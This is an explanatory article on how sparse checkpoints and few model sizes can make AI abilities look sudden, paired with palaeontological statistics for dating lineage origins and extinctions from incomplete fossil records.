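# Sparse checkpoints and the apparent suddenness of new abilities in AI training

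## Checkpoints, evaluations and the claim that abilities appear suddenly

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It acquires its abilities during training, but its developers test those abilities at only a few points in training and a few model sizes. If one test finds no trace of an ability and the next finds it in full, the scores alone are not enough to tell whether it appeared at once or grew in between. The question became prominent when Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that some abilities are absent from small models and then appear in large ones, in a way that nobody could have predicted from the small ones.

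### How developers train and test a model

A model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A model's size is its number of parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 model family, whose largest version has 175 billion parameters. The parameters start with random values, which are set by a number called the seed. The seed often determines other random choices, such as the order of the training text. Two training runs that differ only in their seed can end differently.

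Text reaches the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how poor those predictions were. It is the average of −ln *p* over the text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one quarter for the right token gives a loss of 1.39, and one half gives 0.69. In one training step, the training program runs the model on a batch of text, computes the loss and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have lowered it. A run consists of many thousands of steps. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that programmers specify this procedure but never enter facts or skills by hand, so they find out what a model can do by testing it afterwards.

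A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters at one training step. Anyone who has the file can load it later and test the model as it was at that step. The test is usually a benchmark, which consists of a fixed set of questions and a scoring rule that turns the model's outputs into a score. For example, one question in GPT-3's three-digit addition benchmark is 556 plus 497, and only the answer 1053 earns credit.

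Loss fell predictably across the GPT-3 family. It followed a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in computation cut it by roughly the same proportion, and the biggest models deviated only slightly from the trend. By comparison, a benchmark score that stays near zero for most of the range and then rises sharply looks odd.

### One run tested many times, or many models tested once

Researchers draw such curves from two kinds of record, and readers often mix them up.

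A training-time record follows a single run through its checkpoints. The standard source is *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), a suite of models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, which all saw their training text in the same order. Each model has 154 checkpoints on the same schedule, taken at step 0 (before any training), at the powers of two from 1 to 512, and then at every 1,000th step up to 143,000. Each step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, so 1,000 steps come to about 2.1 billion tokens and the whole run to about 300 billion.

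The checkpoint gap is the amount of training between two consecutive tested checkpoints. For nearly all of a Pythia run, the smallest possible gap is 2.1 billion tokens, or 0.7% of the run. The early checkpoints are much closer together, but they cover only the first 512 steps, about half of one later gap. A researcher who tests every tenth checkpoint to save money has a gap of 10,000 steps, even if the checkpoints in between were saved. Pythia has many checkpoints by the standards of its time. Biderman and colleagues counted the public checkpoints of other well-known families, using the model with the fewest in each family, and found one each for GPT-2, GPT-3 and T5, two for OPT, eight for BLOOM and thirty for GPT-Neo.

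A size record consists of results from models of different sizes, each tested once, at the end of training. OpenAI trained the 13-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 separately from scratch, so the smaller model is not an earlier checkpoint of the larger one. The models also differ in more than size. From the smallest GPT-3 to the largest, the learning rate (which governs how far each step moves the parameters) falls by a factor of ten, and the batch size grows from 0.5 million tokens to 3.2 million.

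It is easy to confuse a curve that compares models of different sizes with one that tracks a single model during training. Computation increases both with model size and as training continues, so it can be the horizontal axis for either curve. Wei and colleagues plotted the first kind against training computation, and they note in the caption that each point is a separate model. A reader who skips the caption may well think the curve shows one model's progress during training.

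A record of ability across model sizes uses only the last step of each training run, so a small model that would have gained the ability with more training scores zero. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether Pythia models could continue a repeated string of digits. They examined ten runs, each with its own seed, at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Larger models learned the task earlier on average. All ten runs succeeded at 160 million and at 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models had not learned the task by the final checkpoint. Someone who looked only at the finished models would have attributed the whole difference to what each size can do, when part of it came from how early the models learned the task.

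### The 2022 claim

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent when smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They add that performance typically stays close to random guessing up to some critical scale and is well above random beyond it, and that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the change. CSET notes that the formal definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the paper's argument depends on both. Taken literally, the definition would include any skill that improved slowly from nothing. A fuller definition has to include the failed extrapolation, so that an emergent ability is one that researchers report as absent in smaller or earlier models and present in larger or later ones, and that extrapolation did not predict.

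Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci's survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), calls this definition the most used in the academic literature and credits Wei's group with cataloguing 137 such abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives the definition, along with the objection that the suddenness may come from the choice of score.

Sudden jumps in ability matter for safety because developers and governments prepare for dangerous abilities partly by extrapolating from models they already tested. If the ability to find and exploit critical software vulnerabilities, CSET's example, appeared between one test and the next, a model could have it before anyone had safeguards ready.

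The best-known curve concerns arithmetic. The benchmark mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication, and GPT-3 models score close to zero on it over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then clearly higher at 13 billion parameters. LaMDA, a family of Google models, follows the same pattern, but its scores don't rise until 68 billion. The scale at which the ability appears therefore depends on the model family and isn't fixed by the skill alone. Wei and colleagues also make this point, noting that on 14 tasks the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, a later Google family, beat chance where GPT-3 and LaMDA models at least twice its size did not.

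### How thin the records were

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes but gave outside users access to only four models, called Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci, without saying how large they were. EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, compared the four models' benchmark scores with the published GPT-3 scores and estimated their sizes at 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, though it acknowledged that this evidence was suggestive, not conclusive. If these estimates are right, Davinci is about 26 times as large as Curie, the next largest of the four.

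The plain addition accuracies reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* show what the missing sizes would have added. Each test prompt contained 50 solved examples before the question.

| Parameters | Probably public | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | no | 2.0% | 0.15% |
| 350 million | yes | 4.1% | 0.45% |
| 760 million | no | 3.5% | 0.30% |
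| 1.3 billion | yes | 4.5% | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | no | 8.9% | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | yes | 11.9% | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | no | 55.5% | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | yes | 100% | 80.4% |

With only the four public sizes, two-digit addition rises from 11.9% to 100% between one model and the next. Adding the 13-billion-parameter model splits that increase almost exactly in half. It helps much less with three-digit addition, where 72 of the 80 percentage points still fall between the last two models, which differ in size by a factor of 13.5. These numbers are consistent with either a steady rise across that interval or a sudden jump somewhere inside it.

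Other model families were also tested at few sizes. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that studies often tested PaLM at only three sizes, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and that performance at the sizes in between is unknown. Wei and colleagues list 540 billion parameters as the scale at which the ability to tell apart the senses of a word emerges, but this figure is the size of the smallest PaLM model that passed the test. The next smaller model had about a ninth as many parameters.

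### Onset, first detection and transition width

Three quantities help to keep such statements straight. Take an invented training run in which accuracy on some task rises from 0 to 100% along an S-shaped curve,

accuracy(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*t* − 40,300)/910)),

where *t* is the training step.

The onset is the point in training at which the ability first passes a stated threshold, whether or not anyone tested there. With a threshold of 50%, the onset is step 40,300. The first detection is the earliest tested point at which a test finds the ability. On the Pythia schedule, accuracy is 42% at step 40,000 and 68% at step 41,000, so the first detection is step 41,000, which is 700 steps late. Wider gaps between checkpoints can delay it further, but it cannot come before the onset unless the test gives a false positive, such as from lucky guesses. The transition width is the amount of training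 performance takes to go from near its floor to near its ceiling, by convention from 10% to 90% of the rise. On this curve, that is 4,000 steps, or about 8.4 billion tokens.

An ability has a definite onset only once a threshold is set. For the same ability in the same run, a 10% threshold puts the onset earlier, at step 38,300, and a 90% threshold puts it later, at step 42,300. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, defines a yes-or-no ability as a continuous score together with a task-specific threshold. Some tasks suggest a natural threshold. Baherwani and colleagues use the point at which the correct token becomes the model's most likely answer. Because they can examine only saved checkpoints, they place that point halfway between the first checkpoint that passes and the one before it.

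The GPT-3 figures have the same ambiguity. Wei and colleagues list three-digit addition and subtraction as emerging at 13 billion parameters, where the model got 8.4% of the additions right. That is well above chance, since a random guess is almost never correct. But someone who required at least half the answers to be right would place the onset between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and could not say where in that range.

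### Four reasons why a curve can look sudden

An ability may seem to appear suddenly because the tests are too far apart. If someone had tested the invented run only at steps 30,000 and 50,000, the scores would have been 0 and 100%, and a rise spread over 4,000 steps would have looked like a jump. Testing more checkpoints between those steps would show the gradual rise. When the comparison is between models of different sizes, filling the gaps means training additional models, which costs far more.

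The scoring rule and the test set may also combine to hide partial progress. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo attribute many of the reported jumps to all-or-nothing scores. A short test can also miss a skill if the model succeeds only once in a thousand tries. Adding checkpoints does not fix this, because each one is scored the same way.

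Chance can also make an ability seem to appear suddenly. Comparisons across model sizes usually include only one training run per size. If some runs learn a skill and others don't, depending on the random seed, an unlucky small run and a lucky large one can make it look as if the skill requires a critical scale. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) argues that the probability that a run learns the skill at all changes continuously with size.

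Finally, the change may really be fast. In the runs that Baherwani and colleagues followed, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one Pythia checkpoint and the next. That is good evidence of a short transition, but after the first thousand steps the checkpoints are too far apart to distinguish a jump that took 900 steps from one that took ten.

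## Estimating when a lineage began from incomplete fossils

A lineage is a species, or a group of species with a common ancestor. Like an ability in a training run, it usually begins some time before anyone can detect it, and palaeontologists have spent decades trying to estimate how long before. Its oldest known fossil shows that it existed by a certain date. How much earlier it could have begun depends on how often it left fossils that people later found, and many disagreements about when lineages began are about that rate.

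### Why the oldest fossil is too young

Most organisms leave no fossil, erosion removes much of the rock that holds the rest, and collectors have searched only part of what remains. The first members of a lineage are therefore very unlikely to be among the fossils collected. Palaeontologists call the resulting gap between a lineage's origin and its oldest known fossil the Jaanusson effect, after the researcher Valdar Jaanusson. It is also called the Sppil-Rongis effect, roughly a backwards spelling of Signor-Lipps, the effect by which a lineage's last known fossil predates its extinction. If the identification and the date are right, a lineage is at least as old as its oldest known fossil.

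Marshall (2019), in *Using the Fossil Record to Evaluate Timetree Timescales*, points out that part of the delay can't be measured from fossils. After two lineages separate, it takes time for either to evolve a feature that a fossil could preserve and a palaeontologist could recognise. Fossils from that period may well exist, but nobody can tell which lineage they belong to. Statistics on fossil finds can therefore estimate only the time between the first recognisable feature and the oldest known specimen that shows it.

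Errors in dating the fossils usually matter less. Radiometric dating measures the decay of radioactive elements in minerals, and Marshall puts its error at typically under 1% of a rock's age. Most fossils must be dated indirectly from other rock layers, which adds some uncertainty, but rarely much compared with the age of the lineage.

### The Strauss-Sadler interval

The gaps between a lineage's known fossils help estimate how long it existed before the oldest one. Ten million years without a find before the oldest fossil would be surprising if the known fossils are about a million years apart, but ordinary if they are typically ten million years apart. Strauss and Sadler (1989), in *Classical Confidence Intervals and Bayesian Probability Estimates for Ends of Local Taxon Ranges*, turned this reasoning into a formula that palaeontologists still use.

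The formula uses the number of fossil horizons, the rock levels where the group has been found, so a hundred shells in one bed count once. Strauss and Sadler assume that the finds follow a Poisson process, meaning that stretches of equal length are equally likely to yield a given number of finds, and that the finds in one stretch don't affect those in another. Given the total number of finds, each is then equally likely to lie anywhere in the true range.

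Suppose that *H* horizons span an observed range *R*, from the oldest find to the youngest. What is the chance that the lineage began more than *rR* before the oldest find? Hold the youngest find fixed and let *L* be the unknown time between the true start and that find. The other *H* − 1 finds fall at random within *L*. If the gap before the oldest find is exactly *rR*, then *L* equals (1 + *r*)*R* and the gap takes up a fraction *r*/(1 + *r*) of it. For the gap to be longer than *rR*, all *H* − 1 finds have to miss that first fraction of *L*. Each one misses it with probability 1/(1 + *r*), so

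P(gap > *rR*) = (1 + *r*)^(−(*H* − 1)).

The unknown *L* has dropped out, so the result holds however old the lineage really is. Setting the right-hand side equal to 1 − *C*, where *C* is the confidence level, gives

*r* = (1 − *C*)^(−1/(*H* − 1)) − 1.

Gingerich and Uhen (1998), in *Classical Confidence Intervals for Temporal Ranges*, reached the same formula independently while trying to date the origin of whales. They calculate the chance that a random find falls inside the observed range as the observed range divided by the true range. One find marks the young end of the range, so they raise this ratio to the power *H* − 1 and set the result equal to the error rate they will accept.

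The last column of the table applies the 95% formula to an observed range of 20 million years.

| Fossil horizons | *r* at 95% | Earliest start, before the first find |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 380 million years |
| 3 | 3.5 | 69 million years |
| 6 | 0.82 | 16 million years |
| 11 | 0.35 | 7.0 million years |
| 36 | 0.089 | 1.8 million years |

Two fossil finds are nearly useless for this estimate, and Strauss and Sadler advise against drawing a range from them. With fewer than six finds, the extension is longer than the observed range.

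Laurin (2012), in *Recent progress in paleontological methods for dating the Tree of Life*, gives a larger figure for two finds, nearly 29 times the observed range. That number answers a different question. It comes from Strauss and Sadler's calculation for both ends of the range jointly, where the aim is 95% confidence that the true start is no more than *rR* before the first find and also that the true end is no more than *rR* after the last. The condition is then

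1 − 2(1 + *r*)^(−(*H* − 1)) + (1 + 2*r*)^(−(*H* − 1)) = *C*,

where the last term corrects for having subtracted the cases in which both ends overshoot twice. For two finds it gives *r* = 28.8. Someone who only wants to know when the lineage began should use 19.

Strauss and Sadler also give a single best estimate. The date of the oldest find makes the observed finds most probable, but it is always later than the true start. Moving that date back by the average gap between finds, *R*/(*H* − 1), removes the bias. With 11 horizons over 20 million years, the shift is 2 million years. For a lineage that is still alive, the range runs to the present and its end doesn't need to be estimated, so all *H* finds help estimate the beginning and the exponent becomes −1/*H*.

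Marshall applies the formula to the human branch after it split from that of chimpanzees. Four African fossil sites represent the early part of this branch. The oldest has yielded *Sahelanthropus*, between 6.5 and 7.5 million years old, and the youngest *Ardipithecus*, about 4.4 million years old. Depending on the true age of *Sahelanthropus*, the 95% limit falls between 10.1 and 12.8 million years ago, and the average-gap estimate between 7.2 and 8.5 million. Marshall left out the later, much more plentiful fossils because the early branch may have been a single lineage, which makes a constant rate of finds at least plausible.

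Sites about 10 million years old have yielded fossils of related species but none from the human or chimpanzee branches. Palaeontologists call such relatives a taphonomic control group, meaning species that fossilise in the same kinds of rock as the lineage in question. When older rocks contain the controls but not the lineage, its absence is better evidence that it had not yet evolved. It isn't proof, because the two groups don't always occur together, and the controls have to come from the region where the lineage probably began.

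### Checking that finds are random

Strauss and Sadler tried their method on late Cretaceous ammonites (extinct shelled relatives of squid) from Seymour Island in Antarctica. The site suited the method's assumptions unusually well because the rock is uniformly fine-grained and specimens were collected in much the same way throughout. Frozen ground kept collectors from digging, so they gathered specimens from the surface. If finds are random, the gaps between them follow an exponential distribution, whose mean equals its standard deviation. Across 13 ammonite ranges, Strauss and Sadler found a slope of 1.05 between the mean and standard deviation of the gaps, close to the expected 1, although one point strongly influenced the result.

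Sadler later mapped the areas between the original collector's measured sections, and found ammonites above their previously known upper limits. Specialists disputed what the highest specimens meant, but the more thorough search extended the known ranges at a site where the record already looked good.

However, passing a test of randomness within the observed range only partly supports using the formula. The formula also assumes the same rate of finds for the period before the oldest known fossil, and there are no finds from that period to test.

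### When fossils get rarer towards the beginning

Marshall notes that a group starts as a single lineage, probably in a small area, and that its earliest members have few of the features that later identify it. A broken fragment of an early member may fit several groups equally well. Recovery potential, the chance of finding a fossil of the group at a given time or rock level, therefore tends to be lower closer to the group's origin. The gaps within the known range are then shorter than the expected gap before it, so the Strauss-Sadler interval is too short.

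Gaps and changes in the rock record also complicate these estimates. Marshall tried to date the origin of *Mellita*, a genus of sand dollar with at least ten fossil localities on the Atlantic coastal plain of the United States. The oldest fossil there is about 4 million years old, and the simple formula puts the 95% limit at about 5 million. But *Mellita* lives only on sand, one of the older formations is mud, and the sequence has long hiatuses, periods that left no rock. When Marshall counted only the thickness of the sandstones, the limit moved to about 10 million years. Even that range may not include the origin, because the earliest relatives come from Uruguay, Argentina and Chile, and the North American fossils may instead record when *Mellita* arrived there.

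In an earlier paper, *Confidence intervals on stratigraphic ranges with nonrandom distributions of fossil horizons* (1997), Marshall had replaced the assumption of uniform recovery with a recovery function, a curve *f*(*t*) that gives the relative chance of finding a fossil at time *t* if the group was alive. The limit is the date at which

area under *f* before the first find = *r* × area under *f* across the observed range,

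with *r* from the Strauss-Sadler formula. This amounts to measuring time in expected finds instead of years. On that scale the finds fall uniformly, so the original derivation still works, and if the curve is flat the method gives the original interval.

With 11 horizons over 20 million years, the uniform formula allows 7 million years before the first find. If recovery in that earlier stretch was a quarter of its average across the observed range, the limit rises to 28 million years. A hiatus of 5 million years adds another 5, because time without rock adds nothing to the area under the recovery curve. If recovery declines fast enough going back in time, there is no limit. For example, if recovery grew exponentially and rose more than about 3.9-fold across the observed range, the entire area under the curve before the first find is too small to satisfy the equation. The finds alone then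 can't exclude any earlier date at 95% confidence.

Marshall suggests building the function from the exposed area of suitable rock, or from water depth for marine animals that lived only at certain depths. It cannot be built from the dates of the group's own fossils because, as Laurin explains, it would then drop to zero just before the first find and leave no room for an earlier origin. The function also has to predict the pattern of finds within the observed range, and palaeontologists should check that it does before using it. Marshall restricts the method to rock sequences that collectors have sampled more or less continuously.

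A plausible function can still fit the data poorly. Laurin describes an attempt to date the origin of Lissamphibia, the group that contains frogs, salamanders and their close relatives. The exposed area of continental sedimentary rock explained less than 6% of the variation in fossil localities over time. A model in which the number of species grew exponentially explained more than 86%, and allowing for mass extinctions raised that to nearly 90%. With those extinctions included, the interval placed the group's origin in the Permian, between about 299 and 252 million years ago. The interval was much longer without the extinctions and, in Laurin's words, "ridiculously short" without any growth in the number of species.

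### Early jawless fish

In *Discriminating signal from noise in the fossil record of early vertebrates*, Sansom, Randle and Donoghue (2015) applied Marshall's method to four extinct groups of armoured jawless fish. They searched the literature for every published occurrence of these groups and counted the fossil horizons in each interval of geological time.

The osteostracans, known from 36 horizons, lived only in fresh water and in very shallow water near the shore. Rocks from those settings become scarce when the sea is high, so sea level is a reasonable proxy for recovery potential. Osteostracan horizons were fewer in intervals of higher sea level, with a correlation of −0.80, and the other groups showed similar correlations (for heterostracans, after leaving out one subgroup with a different pattern). Sansom and colleagues could test a more obvious proxy, the total area of exposed rock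 in western Europe, for three groups, and found no significant correlation with the number of horizons in any of them.

They then used the relation between horizons and sea level to draw a recovery curve for each group, extended it back past the group's first fossil, and calculated, at 99% confidence, how early the group could have begun.

| Group | Oldest fossil, million years ago | Extension, uniform recovery | Extension, sea-level model |
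|---|---|---|---|
| Osteostracans | 433 | 9 million years | 20 million years |
| Galeaspids | 439 | 12 million years | 21 million years |
| Heterostracans | 433 | 4 million years | 17 million years |
| Thelodonts | 458 | 2 million years | 2 million years |

With 36 horizons, *r* at 99% is 0.14. Multiplying this by the osteostracans' observed range of a little over 60 million years gives the uniform-recovery figure of about 9 million years. The sea-level model more than doubles this figure because the sea stood high in the early Silurian, just before the first osteostracan fossils. Few rocks of the right kind date from then, so the lack of fossils is weak evidence that the fish were absent. The model hardly changes the date for thelodonts, which lived in a wider range of settings.

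Evolutionary trees provide a separate check. Two lineages that split from each other are the same age by definition, and jawed vertebrates, close relatives of the osteostracans, have fossils from the Ordovician, which ended about 444 million years ago. The osteostracan branch must therefore go back that far too. Uniform recovery extends the branch back only to 442 million years ago, while the sea-level model extends it to 453 million. This supports the view that uniform recovery gives too short an interval. It is weaker support for the sea-level explanation, since any model that lengthened the interval by a few million years would have passed the same check.

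Two quantities that both drift over time can correlate without any connection, so Sansom and colleagues repeated their test of the correlation behind the curves on the changes from one interval to the next. The correlation held for osteostracans and heterostracans but disappeared for thelodonts. The galeaspid record was too small and had too many gaps for the test. The osteostracan result is therefore better supported than the galeaspid one, although the two extensions are almost the same length.

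The estimate also depends on how one defines the group. Sansom and colleagues split the osteostracans into two main subgroups, with 20 and 13 horizons. Under uniform recovery, the 95% extension rose from 5 million years for the whole group to 8 and 9 million for the subgroups, because each subgroup has fewer finds.

### Birth-death models and other Bayesian estimates

Across many lineages that meet the Strauss-Sadler formula's assumptions, its 95% confidence intervals will miss the true start 5% of the time. This doesn't mean that a particular lineage has a 95% probability of having begun within its interval. Bayesian methods do give such probabilities, but they need a prior, which states how plausible each date was before anyone looked at the fossils. *Molecular and fossil evidence place the origin of cichlid fishes long after Gondwanan rifting* (2013), for instance, combined Marshall's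 recovery function with the prior assumption that cichlids arose in the Triassic or later.

Bayesian and classical methods can give similar results. Strauss and Sadler developed a Bayesian version of their model and used it to estimate the distance in the rock between the extinctions of two Seymour Island ammonites. The 95% interval was −24 to 150 metres, compared with −22 to 153 metres using the classical method. Changing the model itself makes a larger difference.

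The most widely used alternative is the fossilised birth-death model. It starts with one lineage, and every living lineage may then split in two, die out or leave a fossil, each at a constant rate. For each set of rates, the model gives the probability of the evolutionary tree and fossils that palaeontologists have. A Bayesian calculation then averages over many possible rates, giving most weight to those that fit the evidence best. Because it uses the whole tree to estimate the rates, it can date even a lineage with a single fossil. The model also allows for branches that left no fossils, which the Strauss-Sadler formula ignores.

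Didier and Laurin (2021), in *Distributions of extinction times from fossil ages and tree topologies*, compared the two approaches on simulated histories with known extinction times. They simulated 1,000 trees over 200 million years at each of five fossil rates and calculated 95% limits on when lineages died out. Widths in the table are the average time from a lineage's last fossil to the limit, in millions of years, and an error means that the lineage died out after the limit.

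| Fossils per lineage per million years | Strauss-Sadler width | Strauss-Sadler errors | Birth-death width | Birth-death errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 244.0 | 2.4% | 26.3 | 4.9% |
| 0.01 | 181.1 | 3.8% | 21.6 | 5.3% |
| 0.1 | 50.5 | 3.9% | 9.0 | 5.2% |
| 1 | 6.3 | 4.9% | 2.2 | 4.8% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 5.3% | 0.6 | 5.2% |

At the lowest fossil rate, the average Strauss-Sadler interval is longer than the simulated history. These figures cover only lineages with at least two fossils, which the formula requires. At the lowest rate, only 7% of the extinct lineages had that many. When fossils are plentiful, the two methods give nearly the same results.

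A narrow interval also has to be reliable. Didier and Laurin also tried a method that treats each lineage separately. At a rate of 0.1, its intervals averaged only 10.3 million years, but 18% of them missed the true extinction date. The birth-death intervals are narrow too, and they contain the true date about as often as they should.

The simulations gave the method an advantage, though, because they followed the same birth-death model it assumes, including a constant fossil rate. Didier and Laurin acknowledge that real records never meet this condition. The simulations also supplied the correct tree and exact fossil ages. The study concerns extinctions, so its figures are only a guide to how the methods would do on origins. The Strauss-Sadler formula applies equally to either end of a range, but in a birth-death model lineages branch only forwards in time.

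On real fossils, the choice of method sometimes matters little. For the divergence of several bear lineages, Marshall found that birth-death dates had about the same uncertainty as dates from the simple formula based on the same fossils. A more elaborate model can also give a very wide range of dates. Laurin reports a birth-death analysis of primates in which the fossil rate could vary across 14 time intervals. Its 95% interval for the origin of the living groups ran from 54.8 to 98.9 million years ago.

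### The dispute over flowering plants

Flowering plants spread rapidly through the fossil record from about 139 million years ago, early in the Cretaceous. Molecular clocks, which convert differences in DNA between living species into time, usually give older dates. In *Uncertainty in the timing of diversification of flowering plants*, Clark and Donoghue (2025) report molecular estimates ranging from the Late Jurassic, which ended about 145 million years ago, to the Permian, more than 250 million years ago.

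In *Fossil data support a pre-Cretaceous origin of flowering plants* (2021), Silvestro and colleagues estimated the ages of 198 living plant families from fossils alone. They used a Bayesian Brownian bridge, which models the number of species in a family as a random path with fixed ends, from one species at the origin to today's count. They treated fossils as random samples of the species alive at each time. They estimated a 0.998 probability that at least one family predates the Cretaceous.

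Budd, Mann and colleagues (2021), in *Fossil data do not support a long pre-Cretaceous history of flowering plants*, tested the method on 198 simulated families that all began 120 million years ago, well inside the Cretaceous. They gave the families an average of about 12 fossils each, with roughly as many poorly sampled families as in the real data, and ran the original code. The estimated ages were distributed much like those from the real data, and some families appeared to be Jurassic. The calculated probability that at least one family predated the Cretaceous was 0.99996.

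Much of the problem is how Silvestro's team went from single families to the whole group. They treated the age of each family as independent evidence, so small probabilities for each of 198 families combine into near certainty about at least one. If every family had just a 3% probability of predating the Cretaceous, the calculation would give a 0.998 probability that at least one did. Budd and colleagues show the same problem without using fossils. If flowering plants were equally likely to have begun at any time in the last 300 million years, the probability that they began more than 145 million years ago would be 0.517. Applying that probability independently to each of the 198 families raises the result to almost 1.

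Budd and colleagues also doubt that the Brownian bridge adds much to the older formula. The age of a family's oldest fossil and the number of fossils in the family together explained at least 93% of the variation in the estimated ages, and the estimates closely matched those from Strauss and Sadler's method. The oldest dates came mostly from families with few fossils. Of the eight families with average estimates above 131 million years, only two had more than four fossils. When they pooled the families into orders, most groups had more fossils, and the average estimate for every order fell in the Cretaceous or later.

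The simulation is strong evidence against the figure of 0.998, because a method that gives the same answer when the answer is false can't support it. It doesn't show that flowering plants began in the Cretaceous, and Budd and colleagues accept that the earliest branches may well be Jurassic. They object to a long hidden history in which many modern families already existed. Their separate evidence against such a history comes from pollen, which samples ancient vegetation far more widely than leaves and flowers do. The main pollen types appear one after another in Cretaceous rocks, in the order that the evolutionary tree predicts, which would be hard to explain if many of the later families went back deep into the Jurassic.

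Later estimates have moved closer together. Clark and Donoghue argue that molecular clocks disagree with the fossils mainly because researchers differ over which early fossils are flowering plants. Leaving out the doubtful ones, they date the origin of the living group to between the Late Jurassic and the Early Cretaceous. *Integrated analysis of fossils and molecular divergence time estimates a latest Jurassic origin of angiosperms* (2026) uses more than 25,000 fossil occurrences and a tree of 644 species, and finds a short history that begins in the Late Jurassic. The analysis rules out a later origin, but it sets the dates of 110 branching points in the tree with the Brownian bridge model. Budd and colleagues have criticized that model, so it matters how far the result depends on it.

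## How gaps in a record change the apparent speed of events

Palaeontologists use fossils to judge how fast changes happened as well as when they began, for example whether a group of species died out in one catastrophe or over a million years. An incomplete record can make such a change look slower or faster than it was, depending on where the gaps fall.

### Sudden extinctions that look gradual

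In 1982 Signor and Lipps pointed out that a sudden mass extinction can look gradual in the rocks, because the time between the last known fossil and the extinction differs between species. Common species leave fossils until shortly before the extinction, while the last known fossils of rare species tend to be much older.

Take an invented cliff with one sample per metre and 20 species that all died out at the level of its top. Ten are common, and each turns up in half of all samples. The other ten are rare, and each turns up in one sample in twenty. If *p* is the chance of finding a species in any one sample, the chance of finding it at least once in the top *d* samples is

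1 − (1 − *p*)^*d*.

Multiplying this by ten gives the number of species in each group that someone should expect to find within *d* metres of the top.

| Metres from the top | Common species found | Rare species found | Total out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10.0 | 8.7 | 18.7 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.4 | 16.4 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 14.0 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 2.3 | 11.9 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 |

A collector climbing the cliff would see species disappear slowly at first and then faster, although none died out before the top. On average, a common species is missing from only the last sample and a rare one from the last 19. The collector might also wrongly conclude that the extinction hit rare species first.

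The same thing happens in reverse when many species originate together, so a burst of new species would look like a slow build-up. If the 20 species had all appeared at the bottom of the cliff, only five or six would turn up in the first sample, about 12 would turn up in the first five samples, and one or two would still be missing after 40.

Because common species are least affected by this smearing, their last fossils are the best guide to when the extinction happened. *Macrofossil evidence for a rapid and severe Cretaceous–Paleogene mass extinction in Antarctica* (Witts, Whittle and colleagues, 2016) used this to study the end of the Cretaceous on Seymour Island, where Strauss and Sadler had tested their formula on ammonites. Tobin and colleagues had argued for two extinctions there, one at the end of the Cretaceous and another about 300,000 years earlier, 40 metres lower in the rock.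 They linked the earlier one to warming caused by volcanic eruptions in India.

Witts and colleagues studied more than 6,000 fossils of bottom-living molluscs from 377 sampling stations. They had more fossils than the earlier studies, which lengthened the known ranges of many species. They also found a slight decline over the last 40 metres, with the apparent loss of six species. But the most common molluscs mostly vanish immediately below the boundary. In the last 7.5 metres, 11 bottom-living species disappear, together with all eight remaining species of cephalopod (the group that includes ammonites). Witts and colleagues concluded that there was one extinction, and that the earlier decline probably reflects rare species disappearing from the record before they died out.

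This argument is easy to take too far. In a 1995 mailing-list post titled *K/T, Sig-Lipps (or is it Signor-Lip?)*, the palaeontologist Norman MacLeod complained that colleagues were citing gradual disappearances as evidence for a catastrophe, on the grounds that a catastrophe would look gradual. A gradual extinction would look gradual too, so researchers can't tell the two apart from the pattern alone. MacLeod wanted them to test whether the known biases could account for the pattern in each set of fossils. Comparing common species with rare ones is one way to do that.

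Coarse dating can also make an extinction seem slower. *Forty years later* (Marshall, Reddin and Dunhill, 2023) reviews the largest extinctions in the marine record. Researchers usually count these extinctions by geological stage, a standard division of time that often lasts several million years. The last stage of the Triassic may have lasted 7 million years, but the loss of oxygen from the sea that probably caused the extinction took only about 50,000. A rate calculated over the whole stage is therefore around 100 times too low. Very fine divisions can instead hide a long extinction. The series of Late Devonian extinctions barely registered in an analysis that used million-year steps, because the losses were spread over so many of them.

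### False pulses in the Po Plain

Random gaps produce a smooth decline only if the chance of finding each species stays the same throughout the rock, as it did in the invented cliff. Nawrot, Scarponi and colleagues (2018), in *Stratigraphic signatures of mass extinctions*, used living species to study what happens when that chance varies.

They studied four cores drilled through the Po coastal plain in north-east Italy, covering roughly the last 12,000 years. From 229 samples they identified 38,093 specimens of 119 mollusc species, all of which still live in the region. They then imagined that a catastrophe had killed all of them today. The top of each core would mark the extinction. In a perfect record, all 119 species would reach it, but only six did.

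The last finds form clusters that look like several separate waves of extinction, whereas random gaps alone would make them thin out smoothly below the top. In the two cores nearer the sea, most of the last finds lie around the level where the sea reached furthest inland. This is a condensed interval, a thin layer of slowly accumulated sediment that covers a long time. The cores further inland have a large cluster just below the point where lagoon deposits change to swamp deposits.

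Nawrot and colleagues identified two causes. First, the local environment changed. As river deltas built outwards and the water became shallower, species that prefer deeper water disappeared from these places but survived further out. The depth preferences came from a modern survey of the Adriatic sea floor rather than from the cores. Second, some layers contain far more shells than others. A rare species is most likely to turn up in a shell-rich layer, so the last finds of many rare species are in those layers.

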